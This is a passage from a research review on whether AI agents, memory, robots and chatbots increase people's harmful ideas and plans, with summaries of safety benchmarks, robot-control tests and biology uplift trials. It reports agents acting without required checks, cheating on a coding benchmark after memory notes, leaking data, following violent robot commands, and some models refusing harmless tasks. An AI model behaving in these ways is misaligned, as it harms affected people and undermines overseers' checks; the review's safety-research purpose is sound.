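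Another measure in the paper counts any answer without certain refusal phrases as a success. By this measure, the agent based on Qwen2.5-72B complied with 77% of the requests, compared with 10% according to the judge. An agent writing a long report can probably decline, or stay harmless, without using one of those phrases, so the judge's figures are more believable.

To find out which part of the agent was responsible, the researchers added its features to one model, QwQ-32B, step by step.

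| Setup | Compliance | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 7% | 0.01 |
| With a research role | 16% | 1.70 |
| With a role and web access | 19% | 1.99 |
| With a role, web access and long examples | 23% | 1.96 |
| Full agent | 42% | 2.31 |

The largest jump in compliance comes from the full multi-step process. When the team removed web access from the full agent, compliance stayed about the same but the harm score fell to 1.71. So in this agent, search mostly made the reports more useful for causing harm, and the way the agent organised its work made it less likely to refuse. (The 7% for the model alone conflicts with the 0% in the paper's main comparison, so small differences in the table may not mean much.)

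In AgentReveal, by contrast, most of the increase came from the page. Both findings may be right, since AgentReveal used a single page chosen for its relevance and no research roles, so it couldn't detect the effects of a longer process.

The effect was smaller for GPT-5.4, a newer model, with compliance rising from 0 to 10% and the harm score from 1.69 to 1.99. A score of 1.69 without any compliance suggests that safe, informative answers can also raise the score somewhat. Chen and colleagues also built a monitor that watched the model's internal activity and stopped the process when it looked harmful. The monitor cut compliance by the QwQ-32B agent from 42% to 5%, although they warn that it may also block harmless research.

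*SciHazard* tests more agents, with 2,400 hazardous questions from 12 disciplines. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SciHazard*, calculate a score for each answer:

harm score = severity × *R* × (executability + net-new risk) ÷ 8

Severity runs from 1 to 5, and *R* is 0 for a refusal and 1 otherwise. Executability measures whether someone could follow the answer, and net-new risk measures how much the answer adds to public knowledge. Both run from 1 to 4. An answer to a question of severity 4 that is quite executable (3) but adds nothing new (1) scores 4 × 1 × (3 + 1) ÷ 8 = 2.

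Deep research agents did worse on average than the same models alone. Eight of the nine agent setups have a matching model in the results, and for these the average rises from 0.95 for the model alone to 1.54 for the agent, or by 62%. The difference is smaller when all nine setups are compared with the ordinary models (1.50 against 1.14, or 32%), but that comparison is less fair because the two groups use mostly different models.

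Most of the increase comes from fewer refusals. OpenAI's o3 refused 82% of the questions, while its deep research version refused 45%. When the agents did answer, they scored lower than the model alone in seven of the eight pairs, and net-new risk rose in only three. This suggests that deep research doesn't generally make each answer more dangerous, though the comparison is imperfect because an agent that refuses less also answers different questions. The exception was Gemini Deep Research, which refused slightly more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro but gave considerably more harmful answers.

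Results vary even more across specialised scientific agents. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) tested four GPT models in five such agents with 50 harmful chemistry requests, each sent three times. On its own, GPT-5.2 gave at least one harmful answer to 2% of the requests. This rose to 72% in DrugAgent but stayed at 2% in STELLA. None of the five agents made the newer GPT-6-Luna more likely to comply with plain requests, but they raised the success rate of deliberate attacks from 2% to between 8% and 30%. No expert checked whether the harmful answers were chemically correct.

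### Memory, reasoning and teams of agents

Agents increasingly keep notes between sessions, and even harmless notes can lead them to behave badly in later tasks. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), a user told an agent to stop asking for confirmation during routine clean-up work. With its own notes from that session, Claude Sonnet 4.6 later acted without a necessary check in 66 to 81% of simulated high-stakes tasks, compared with under 1% without notes. Notes from legitimate repairs to outdated software tests also raised Claude Opus 4.8's rate of cheating on a coding benchmark from 29% to 74%, but barely changed Claude Fable 5's rate.

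How much an agent remembers may matter too. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found that violations such as leaking private information or making unauthorised commitments became more common as harmless memories accumulated. In both studies the later tasks were ordinary, so they don't show whether memory makes an agent more willing to help with revenge. It seems possible that a note such as "doesn't like being questioned" could make an agent less likely to object.

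The best evidence suggests that agents are less likely to comply with harmful requests after they have done some ordinary tasks. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) gave seven open models 400 harmful tasks, either at the start of a session or after up to 20 ordinary tasks. All seven were safer after 20 tasks, by 9 to 52 percentage points. The least safe model, Llama-3.1-8B, avoided harm in 6% of cases at the start, 39% after one ordinary task and 58% after 20. Since most safety tests put the harmful request first, they may overstate how often these agents comply in the middle of a session.

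These results may be compatible. Liang and colleagues' notes contained a permission that the agents applied too broadly, while Sun and colleagues' ordinary tasks gave no such permission. The content of an agent's memory may therefore matter more than the amount.

Very long contexts have less predictable effects. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) reports that as context grew to 200,000 tokens (word fragments), GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to 10%.

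Evidence on longer reasoning is also mixed. *PowerBench* (2026) tested eight models on requests that would shift power from some people to others. Turning on reasoning multiplied the odds of refusal by 0.31 at the first level of effort and 0.21 at the second. A model that refused half of the requests without reasoning would refuse about 24% at the first level and 17% at the second. The confidence interval for the 0.31 figure is wide, from 0.11 to 0.88. Fewer refusals could be an improvement if some of the requests were legitimate.

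By contrast, *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found that more reasoning improved refusal when a harmful aim became apparent only after the model worked through a long text. Reasoning may explain both results if it helps a model detect hidden harm but also gives it more opportunity to find an acceptable reading of an open request. Neither experiment tests this directly.

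Splitting work between agents has no consistent effect either. *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety* (2026) compared sending 30 harmful scenarios directly to a model with sending them through a pipeline of agents.

| Model family | Direct compliance | Compliance through the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 43.3% | 31.1% |
| Claude | 17.8% | 1.1% |
| Gemini | 8.9% | 37.8% |
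| DeepSeek | 35.6% | 43.3% |

Average compliance rises only slightly, from 26.4% to 28.3%, even though Claude's falls almost to zero and Gemini's quadruples. A company that tested only one of these model families could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the others.

How agents communicate may matter more than how many there are. In *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the probability that a model's answer began with a refusal was 0.82 when the model worked alone, 0.84 when it received text messages from another agent, and 0.29 when the agents exchanged internal signals through a link trained only on harmless tasks. Status can also matter. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) found that agents in a lower-status role complied more often with unsafe prompts from a higher-status agent, though some of those prompts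 were mild, such as a request for a dirty joke.

### From a model's answer to a person's idea

In the tests of harmful requests, the researchers gave the model a harmful aim at the start, so the results mostly measure help with an idea that someone already has. For example, if a man decides to spread a rumour about his neighbour and a research agent writes him a detailed plan, the agent gets a high harm score even though spreading the rumour was the man's idea.

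Harm scores also don't count the harmful ideas that people get from harmless answers, such as the idea of filing a malicious complaint after reading about local building rules. Search could make such ideas more common because it supplies local and recent facts that people can misuse in ways no filter would detect.

The requests in AgentReveal also differ from everyday revenge. A quarter concerned copyright, and only 21 of the 320 concerned harassment, probably the closest category. When agents fetched a page, harassment requests had the lowest average score of the seven categories (1.51) and the smallest rise apart from copyright (0.40). The overall rise of 0.86 is therefore a poor guide to how much search would change a model's answers about an annoying neighbour, and an even poorer guide to how much it would change the user's ideas.

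Model outputs show what a user could copy. People who lack ideas for revenge can easily get them from an agent that usually complies with requests to plan it, but not from one that reliably refuses. The outputs don't show how many people would use those ideas. A long report might give someone a method he would never have thought of, or it might be so tedious that he gives up.

An experiment could measure how web search and multi-step research affect harmful idea generation. It could ask people for revenge ideas, randomly assign each person a chatbot without search, the same chatbot with search, a research agent or no AI, and then ask for ideas again. Raters could mark which new ideas came directly from an AI answer and which the participants developed themselves.

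## Robots, drones and driverless vehicles

An agent that works only through a computer can write to a neighbour or complain about him to the council, but a robot can stand outside his front door. This new means of causing harm may give people new ideas. It may also make them more willing to carry out a plan, because they don't have to be there. And a language model controlling a robot may do things that it would refuse to help with in a chat. Nearly all the evidence is about the model's behaviour, and researchers have hardly studied how robots affect people's ideas.

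The effect of a body is also hard to separate from that of autonomy. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes embodied AI as the overlap between agentic AI and classical robots, which excludes an industrial arm that can't reason. Comparing a chatbot with embodied AI in this sense changes both whether the system has a body and whether it acts on its own. In the prank experiment by Theobald and colleagues, an on-screen avatar, which has no body, did not make ideas more harmful than a notebook did.

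### What people notice a robot can do

The psychologist James Gibson used the word "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal. A tree may offer food or refuge from predators. A tool's affordances are what someone can do with it, whether or not its designer intended them. Donald Norman, who wrote about the psychology of everyday objects, distinguished what a tool can do from what people think it can do. A hidden affordance is one that people overlook, and a false affordance is one that they see but that doesn't exist.

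The Memopark was a Swiss clockwork timer that reminded drivers when their parking meter was about to run out. In the 1970s, the Provisional IRA noticed that the same timer had a less obvious use in making bombs, and used it often because it was cheap and reliable.

Robots could lead to harmful ideas in the same way. Someone who thinks of a delivery robot as a way to move groceries may later realise that it could also block his neighbour's driveway. Knowing what robots can do might be enough to give him this idea, even if he doesn't own one.

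AI can also identify ways to misuse a robot. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave GPT-4.1 a list of the objects in a patient's room and a hospital robot's skills, and asked it to invent harmful commands. It wrote 30 commands for each of six kinds of harm but consistently refused to write any for another three, so a smaller model wrote those. One command told the robot to ignore an emergency alarm. The researchers didn't rate how original the commands were, and many people could have thought of this one. Still, someone with a grudge but no idea how to act on it could get a list of harmful commands in much the same way.

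A model can suggest false affordances too. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) asked four chatbots whether a robot could direct criminals and permitted visitors into separate lines at the entrance to a secure building. Three called this feasible, although nobody can tell from people's appearance whether they are criminals. A false affordance often makes a plan fail, but here the failure would hurt people, because the robot would treat innocent visitors as criminals.

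Terrorists have rarely started with the most advanced technology. They found knives and vehicles sufficient while politicians were warning about weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. If this pattern holds, robots will inspire more harmful ideas once they are commonplace. Small drones are closer to that point than humanoid robots.

Perlo and colleagues sort the risks of embodied AI into four categories:

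- physical: deliberate harm and accidents;
- informational: violations of privacy and misinformation;
- economic: lost jobs, inequality and concentration of power;
- social: discrimination, unclear liability, a lack of transparency and trust, and unhealthy relationships between people and robots.

Many of these risks don't depend on anyone thinking of a way to hurt someone. A robot can injure a person because its model misunderstood the scene, and an employer can replace workers without wishing them ill. Deliberate physical harm and privacy violations are the most relevant to harmful ideation. A robot can follow someone around, for example, while a fixed security camera records only one place. The list covers possible harms but doesn't estimate how often people would think of them.

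### Acting from a distance

Someone who sends a robot doesn't have to face the victim or stay where witnesses might recognise him. This probably affects whether people act on harmful ideas more than whether they think of them. For example, someone whose neighbour cheated him may have thought long ago of throwing eggs at the neighbour's windows, but dropped the idea because the whole street would see him. Since people never carry out most of their ideas, removing a reason to drop them could matter more than adding a few new ones.

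Distance, like delegation, may make people feel less responsible, but the two can occur separately. The pilot of a remote-controlled drone may be far away but decides every movement, while someone who tells a robot in the same room to "deal with" a problem decides very little. Drones without AI already let people act from a distance, but AI reduces the skill and attention the user needs. A robot can get stuck at the scene, which could make its owner easier to find.

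### What the controlling model agrees to do

Azeem and colleagues, from King's College London, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Birmingham, ran an early test of which harmful tasks chatbots would accept for a robot. They asked four chatbots from December 2023 whether each of 31 tasks, including theft, blackmail and poisoning, was acceptable. Microsoft's CoPilot accepted one, Google's Gemini three, ChatGPT eight and HuggingChat ten. All four accepted taking mobility aids, such as wheelchairs, from their users.

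The chatbots were worse at rejecting harmful tasks when the task described an action without naming the crime. All four rejected "sexual predation", but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted a task that involved photographing a shower room. This is worrying because people usually instruct robots by describing actions.

In a separate test, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B chose how a robot should treat people with different characteristics. GPT-3.5 assigned low trust to blind and paralysed people as partners in factory work. Mistral 7B gave a probability of at least 70% to rating Palestinian, Muslim and Middle Eastern people as high security risks. The user had no harmful aim, so the harm came from the model.

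The researchers treat a single failure as enough to call a system unsafe, as engineers would with a critical aircraft part. Lindahl (2025), writing for Carnegie Mellon, reports that they want independent safety certification for robots. The single-failure standard is sensible for certification, but it doesn't show how often a robot would do harm. Each chatbot rated the tasks for acceptability only once, none controlled a robot, and all are now very old.

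Nakao and Takemoto tested 72 models, released between January 2024 and April 2026, on 270 harmful commands. The models controlled a simulated hospital robot and could refuse a command or choose actions for the robot. Another model judged whether each response broke the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

On average, 54.4% of responses complied with the harmful commands, but the rate ranged from 6.3% to 98.1% across models. The median was 23.7% for commercial models and 72.8% for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Newer models were generally safer. Most models carried out harmless versions of the commands, refusing 11.9% of them on average, so the safer models weren't just refusing everything. Adding a reminder to act responsibly hardly helped the 17 worst models, whose average compliance rate fell from 90.1% to 84.6%.

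These figures show how readily models misuse a robot, but not whether having a robot makes them more likely to act harmfully. To test that, researchers have to give the same model the same task with and without a body.

### The same task in chat and on a robot

*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet et al., 2026) compared seven commercial models on five dangerous tasks. The models refused 73% of requests for written instructions, but 19% of requests to do the tasks themselves with a simulated two-armed robot, whose cameras showed them the scene. Six of the models then controlled a real robot in the same way and refused in 18% of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every written request but never refused on the real robot.

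The models often didn't recognise the objects, but this doesn't fully explain their behaviour. Three of the tasks were putting a pressurised can on a burner, a screwdriver in a toaster and a power bank in water. When the researchers told the models that they controlled a robot and asked for a written plan, the models refused these tasks 82% of the time. When the models actually controlled the simulated robot and had the same list of objects, they never refused.

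However, these three tasks are closer to accidents than to attacks, because the instructions sound ordinary and the model has to work out the danger. Only one of the five tasks, stabbing a baby doll, was openly violent. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol never refused it in their 40 trials on the real robot, and often mistook the doll for something else. The other four models refused in 70 of 78 trials. Both Claude models in the study had agreed to every written request from users for the same task. So controlling a robot doesn't always make models more willing to follow a violent instruction, and the overall fall in refusals is better evidence about hidden hazards than about malicious users.

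*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) splits the move from chat to robot into smaller steps. It gave six models eleven tasks in which the instruction was innocent but the scene made it dangerous, such as putting samples away in a fridge when one contains *Salmonella*. If a model declined, the operator insisted up to three times.

| Setting | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| Chat about what an imagined robot should do | 14% |
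| Chat in which the model is told that it is the robot | 13% |
| The same, with a picture of the scene | 24% |
| Writing a complete plan of robot commands | 32% |
| Acting step by step, with written reports of what happens | 38% |
| Acting step by step, with a simulated arm and camera images | 47% |

The total rise of 33 percentage points is quite robust, since unsafe actions became more common in all eleven tasks. The effects of the individual changes are much less certain. Switching from a complete plan to acting step by step, the change closest to adding autonomy, adds 7 points. Introducing the simulated arm adds another 9, but this change also replaces written reports with images. With only eleven tasks, neither increase is statistically distinguishable from zero.

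A single odd task can also create an apparent effect. In the mug task, the mug was a picture on a monitor, but the written report described it as "on the screen", and most models took this to mean that a real mug was standing there. Without this task, acting step by step raises the figure only from 33.5% to 33.8%.

The overall increase comes entirely from the three open-weight models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, acted unsafely in 2% of cases in the first chat setting and 80% with the simulated arm. The three commercial models showed no measurable increase. This conflicts with Sun and colleagues' finding that every commercial model they tested, including two that Alt also tested, refused less often when it controlled a robot. The results may differ because Alt's tasks often included labels or records that pointed to the hazard, while Sun and colleagues' tasks required the models to infer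 more. If so, the commercial models are worse at detecting danger in a physical scene than at refusing once they have detected it.

In 73% of the unsafe cases in Alt's study, the model had pointed out the hazard before acting. Models that had first declined gave way to the operator more often when they acted step by step (22%) than in chat (10%). Claude Fable 5.2 followed the original instruction in only 2 of 220 step-by-step cases, but in 54 others it gave way when the operator insisted. The two GPT models never gave way, but they failed to complete 20% and 28% of the harmless tasks in these settings.

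Alt's operators had no harmful aim, so the results don't show how models would respond to someone who wants to hurt people. Models could refuse such a person more readily if his aim is obvious, but he would also have more reason to keep insisting.

In *Beyond alignment*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) argue that robots need several layers of safeguards that take the situation into account. George Pappas, the senior author, explains in Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) that a robot can safely pour hot water into a mug but not onto someone's hand. The team recommends explicit rules for the model, checks at several points in the system, and training data about safety. A check for a hand under the kettle would work whether or not the user meant harm. It would be less useful against harm that looks like ordinary behaviour, such as parking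 a delivery robot across a neighbour's driveway.

### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that compares the harmful ideas people generate with and without access to a robot. NCITE planned to study physical AI as well as agents, but the abstract of the June 2026 study by d'Amato and colleagues mentions only an autonomous system, not a robot.

The New Daily's *AI peer pressure?* (2020) describes the closest experiment with people, in which University of Southampton researchers had participants play a simulated gambling game. Those who played with a robot that encouraged risks took significantly more of them than those who played alone. This suggests that a robot can influence people's choices, but the players weren't trying to hurt anyone, and the robot was a companion rather than a tool. A chatbot's encouragement might have had the same effect.

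Researchers would need at least four groups to separate the effect of a body from the effect of autonomy, all using the same model with the same safeguards. Everyone would read the same provocation and think of ways to get back at the wrongdoer. The harm ratings in this example are made up and use the 1-to-4 scale from revenge tests.

| | User gives each command | AI chooses the steps |
|---|---|---|
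| Acts only online | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Controls a robot | 2.3 | 2.7 |

If researchers compared only the first group (2.0) with the last (2.7), they would find a difference of 0.7 without knowing its cause. With all four groups, they can see that the robot adds 0.3 points when the user gives each command and 0.5 when the AI chooses the steps. Averaging the two gives the effect of the body:

effect of a body = [(2.3 − 2.0) + (2.7 − 2.2)] ÷ 2 = 0.4

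The same calculation across the rows gives 0.3 for autonomy. The effect of having a body is also 0.2 points larger when the AI is autonomous, which a study of only robots or only agents would not show.

The system in the first group must be able to act online, such as by sending a message when told to. If it could only talk, the robot would differ from it both in having a body and in being able to act. A control group without AI would show whether any of the four systems leads people to more harmful ideas than they would have on their own.

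Another group could read a description of the robot but have no access to it. If this group had as many new harmful ideas as people who could use the robot, noticing what it makes possible would explain the effect better than having access to it. A harmless task would test whether robots make people more inventive in general, which is quite possible while robots are still a novelty.

As with any change in uplift, testing whether a physical body matters more when the system is autonomous would take far more people than testing the body's average effect. Using a simulated robot would make a large sample affordable and keep anyone from getting hurt, but people might take it less seriously than a real one.

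Researchers could measure the effect of distance by telling half of the people with a robot that they would have to stand beside it while it acted, and telling the other half that they could stay at home. They could then compare how much each group wants to carry out its ideas.

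## Whether AI help makes plans better, and for whom

A harmful idea does little damage if nobody can carry it out, so it matters whether AI helps people turn ideas into workable plans. Most trials of this concern biology, because AI companies and governments worry that AI could help untrained people make biological weapons. Because the researchers give participants a goal, often a harmless stand-in for dangerous work, the trials can test whether AI makes people more capable but not whether it makes them want to hurt anyone.

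In an early trial, RAND, an American research institute, had 15 teams plan a biological attack and randomly gave them either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. According to Gupta and colleagues, the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64), meaning that if the AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. But even if RAND had divided the teams as evenly as possible, the trial could reliably detect only a very large effect, of about 1.5 standard deviations or more. It also used models from the summer of 2023, so it is now mostly of historical interest.

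### Biology on a computer

By February 2026 there was evidence of large gains, at least on tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets of tests. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had a scientific or technical background and could program, typically did one longer task, either with or without AI. Everyone could use the internet. Those working with AI could also use several leading models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

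AI raised average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe the AI users as 4.16 times more accurate, and a later review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), repeats this. But 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87):

odds ratio = [*p*₁ ÷ (1 − *p*₁)] ÷ [*p*₀ ÷ (1 − *p*₀)]

where *p*₁ is the accuracy with AI and *p*₀ the accuracy without it. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4. That is still a large gain, although people with AI got more than four out of five answers wrong.

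The gain varied a lot between tasks, as four of them show.

| Task | Novices without AI | Novices with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Practical virology questions | 5% | 28% |
| Questions about laboratory work with human pathogens | 10% | 41% |
| A short DNA design task | 17% | 78% |
| A long virology design task | 58% | 53% |

On the long virology task, the researchers gave everyone the scientific paper that contained the most important information. They suspect this is why AI made no difference, since people didn't have to find the paper themselves. If so, much of AI's value is in finding the right source. But the researchers also accidentally left out a required part of the instructions, so this result is less reliable than the others.

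Novices with AI outscored experts without it on three of the four tests both groups took, including the virology questions, on which the experts scored 22%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, so the comparison doesn't show that AI makes a novice as good as an expert.

AI help also didn't make people good judges of their own answers. When AI users said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with roughly 35% for people without AI. Someone certain of a bad plan may be more likely both to try it and to fail.

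### When people do worse than the AI alone

Novices with AI often scored lower than the AI alone. On the molecular biology questions, novices with AI scored 25%, while the AI alone scored 49%.

Part of the gap seems to arise because Zhang and colleagues mostly compare people with the best model on each test, which participants couldn't have identified in advance. On the pathogen questions, novices with AI scored 41.3%, slightly above the 41.1% that the models averaged on their own.

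People probably also replaced good answers from the models with worse ones. Among the AI users, 83% tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. Those who deferred more to the AI tended to do better. For example, suppose a model is right 49% of the time, and a user replaces a random half of its answers with their own, which are right 5% of the time. The user would score 27%, close to the actual result.

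Checking an AI's work is normally sensible, but it can make the result worse when the checker knows much less than the AI. Novices may therefore get better results by handing a whole task to an agent than by working through it with a chatbot. If so, trials of chatbot users underestimate how much AI could help them.

The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, on which people with AI scored 28%, compared with 21% for the best model alone. Zhang and colleagues think going back and forth with an AI is especially useful for open-ended questions. But a few participants found questions from this test posted in full online, so the researchers stopped using it early. Some of the advantage may have come from the internet.

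### In a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps with hands-on work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone in a laboratory, in four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The five tasks together model the process of making a virus. Participants knew the goal of each task but had no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones.

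Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, which was the main outcome. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by about three quarters.

The trial was much less informative than Hong and colleagues had hoped because almost everyone failed. They had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the success rate they saw without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

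The other outcomes suggest a modest benefit. People with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI arm succeeded, compared with 55% of the control arm (p = 0.059). Those in the AI arm also succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of the AI arm and 62% of the control arm succeeded, a statistically significant difference. This result is less convincing because excluding people after random assignment can make the two groups less comparable.

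Combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, according to their model) from 0.74 to 2.62. They also estimate an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. They chose this analysis after the trial, but it uses far more of the data than the main outcome does. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, but these results aren't independent, because only people who complete one step can attempt the next.

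A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, had a similar result with only ten people. The volunteers, employees with no laboratory experience, tried a routine three-day procedure with bacteria. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 and the internet succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI had no effect, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about 26% of the time.

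Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the pilot doesn't show what people could do with only an AI. After a second attempt, the AI group had four successes. The paper reports three for the control group, but the successes it describes add up to two.

### Why the gains shrink at the bench

Zhang and colleagues used many of the same models as Hong and colleagues, and both studies compared AI with the internet alone, so differences between models or baselines are unlikely to explain why they found such different gains. Chance might explain some of the difference. The confidence interval for Zhang and colleagues' result implies that AI multiplied accuracy by at least about 2.4, while the upper limit for a typical laboratory task is 2.6. The ranges overlap slightly, but the gain was probably smaller in the laboratory.

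AI probably helps more on written tests than in the laboratory mainly because it can produce a written answer by itself. Someone who knows nothing about virology can copy a correct answer and get full marks. In a laboratory, the same person still has to measure tiny amounts of liquid, keep samples clean and notice when cells look unhealthy. Hong and colleagues note that demonstrations may teach these skills better than text does. Participants in both arms of their trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

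AI can also give bad instructions about things it can't see. When the Los Alamos team tested a version of ChatGPT with audio and video, it often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The version used in the pilot seemed to avoid this, but some people said its long answers slowed them down.

Novices may not notice such mistakes or know what to ask. Experts write most test questions, and they use the right technical terms and include the relevant details, while a beginner may only be able to say that something looks wrong. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the hardest tasks. People with AI submitted their first orders sooner than the control group, but were no more likely to order the right things. Using AI more also didn't predict success at growing cells.

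Between the second and eighth weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it helped.

A large improvement in plans can also be real but hard to detect in the final results. Suppose AI raises the chance that a novice finds a sound procedure from 20% to 40%, but only one in ten novices can carry out a sound procedure. The overall success rate then rises from 2% to 4%. In a trial with 75 people in each arm, we would expect one or two to succeed without AI and three with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI would still have doubled the success rate, which would matter a great deal if the task were dangerous and many people tried it.

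### Questions are easier than plans

Physical skill can't be the whole explanation, because AI has also given limited help with long plans that exist only on paper.

In the largest trial of such plans, by Gupta and colleagues with 527 people, the AI met the threshold for material uplift only for radiological weapons. For chemical weapons, experts rated its instructions as at least expert-level in 69% of cases, but it didn't improve the technical quality of people's plans enough to meet the threshold. It improved some of the non-scientific parts when people revised an existing plan, but also not by enough.

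In at least one field, the results for writing a new plan and revising an existing one were statistically significant but in opposite directions. An AI may therefore help people write new plans but make existing plans worse, or the reverse.

The trial is large overall, but the comparisons within each field are small. For biological weapons, 49 people wrote their plans with AI from the start and 90 without it. With groups of this size, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, and the team's correction for testing many measures raises that minimum. AI could therefore have improved the biological plans somewhat without the trial detecting it. Amazon later trained the model to be safer, and it no longer crossed the threshold for any weapon type in a follow-up test.

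The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published by the company Reflection AI in November 2026, describes a much smaller trial of its first open-weight model, Beam. Ten people used Beam to plan how to recreate a dangerous virus, and ten others used Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. None of them had a scientific or technical education. They had five hours and could use only their assigned model, whose name the researchers hid. An expert then scored the written plans against 14 weighted criteria.

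| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Scored zero | 9 | 8 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Mean score | 0.4 | 6.6 |

One Kimi user, who scored 56, accounts for almost all of the difference between the means. Without that person, the Kimi group's mean would be about 1.1. The trial therefore provides almost no evidence about which model is safer.

Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, but the trial can't show this because nobody worked without AI. The trial measures only the difference between the two models.

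Ten people are also too few to rule out a dangerous minority. If one of ten users does well, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such users runs from about 0.3% to 45%. For this kind of risk, the person who scored 56 may matter more than the eight who scored zero, but his score doesn't affect the median. It would be worth finding out whether he was lucky, unusually able or better at using the AI.

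Nine of the ten people who used Beam scored zero. Beam itself correctly answered 61% of questions about laboratory work with human pathogens, about twice the score that Reflection AI gives as a reference for human experts, so its knowledge was not the obstacle. On a test, the AI is given the questions, but someone writing a plan has to work out which questions to ask, in what order, and whether the answers fit together.

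### How much the user already knows

"Novice" means very different things in these trials. Reflection AI recruited people with no scientific education, while Gupta and colleagues required at least one relevant university-level course for every weapon type except nuclear. In Anthropic's trial for its Claude Mythos 5 model, the "non-experts" had doctorates in chemistry.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes the trial, in which seven chemists planned a chemical attack with AI and three with only the internet. The AI group used an earlier version of the model without its usual safeguards. Anthropic reports "significant uplift" over the internet-only group but gives no scores, and with only three chemists in that group, one unusually weak participant could change the result. Anthropic also found that the model performed better on scientific tasks when its user knew more.

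Another of Anthropic's exercises tested whether AI can replace specialist knowledge. Six PhD biologists each worked with someone skilled at using AI, and each pair had 16 hours to design a way of protecting crops from an engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant diseases, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs.

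Anthropic took this as a sign that AI had cancelled out the specialists' advantage, but a random ranking would put generalists in the top two places 20% of the time. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for the newer Mythos 5.1 reported a repeat with five teams. This time the specialists were slightly ahead, although the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart.

Both results are consistent with AI leaving specialists only a small advantage. Neither shows how much the AI contributed, because every team had it. The generalists also had years of training in biology, so narrowing the gap between them and the specialists is very different from bringing a beginner up to a biologist's level.

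The September exercises give a plausible reason why knowledge still matters. Mythos 5.1 produced optimistic plans and dismissed real obstacles until someone challenged it, then readily changed its answers. People who knew how to challenge it caught more errors, while others left them in their plans. The plant disease specialists, for example, noticed that several resistance genes conflicted, which the AI had missed. A group of Anthropic's science fellows also needed their expertise to ask questions that produced useful answers, and their plans still had significant gaps.

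Experts could make the best plans with AI without gaining the most from it. Suppose plans by a beginner, a trained biologist and a leading specialist would score 1, 4 and 8 out of 10 without AI, and 2, 7 and 9 with it. The specialist still has the best plan, but the biologist gains three points and the others gain only one each. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly suggests that people with basic university training may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

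The idea is reasonable, but none of these trials tests it properly. Hong and colleagues found no sign that AI helped people with more biology experience more than others, but almost all of their participants had very little biology experience. A better test would recruit people at several levels of expertise and randomly give half of each group an AI.

Holzner and colleagues found that AI seems to help laypeople more than professionals with ordinary creative work. The pattern could be different for technical plans, because a beginner can use a good story idea as it is but has to check and adapt a technical plan before it will work. AI might therefore give complete beginners many more harmful ideas without making them much better at carrying out the difficult ones.

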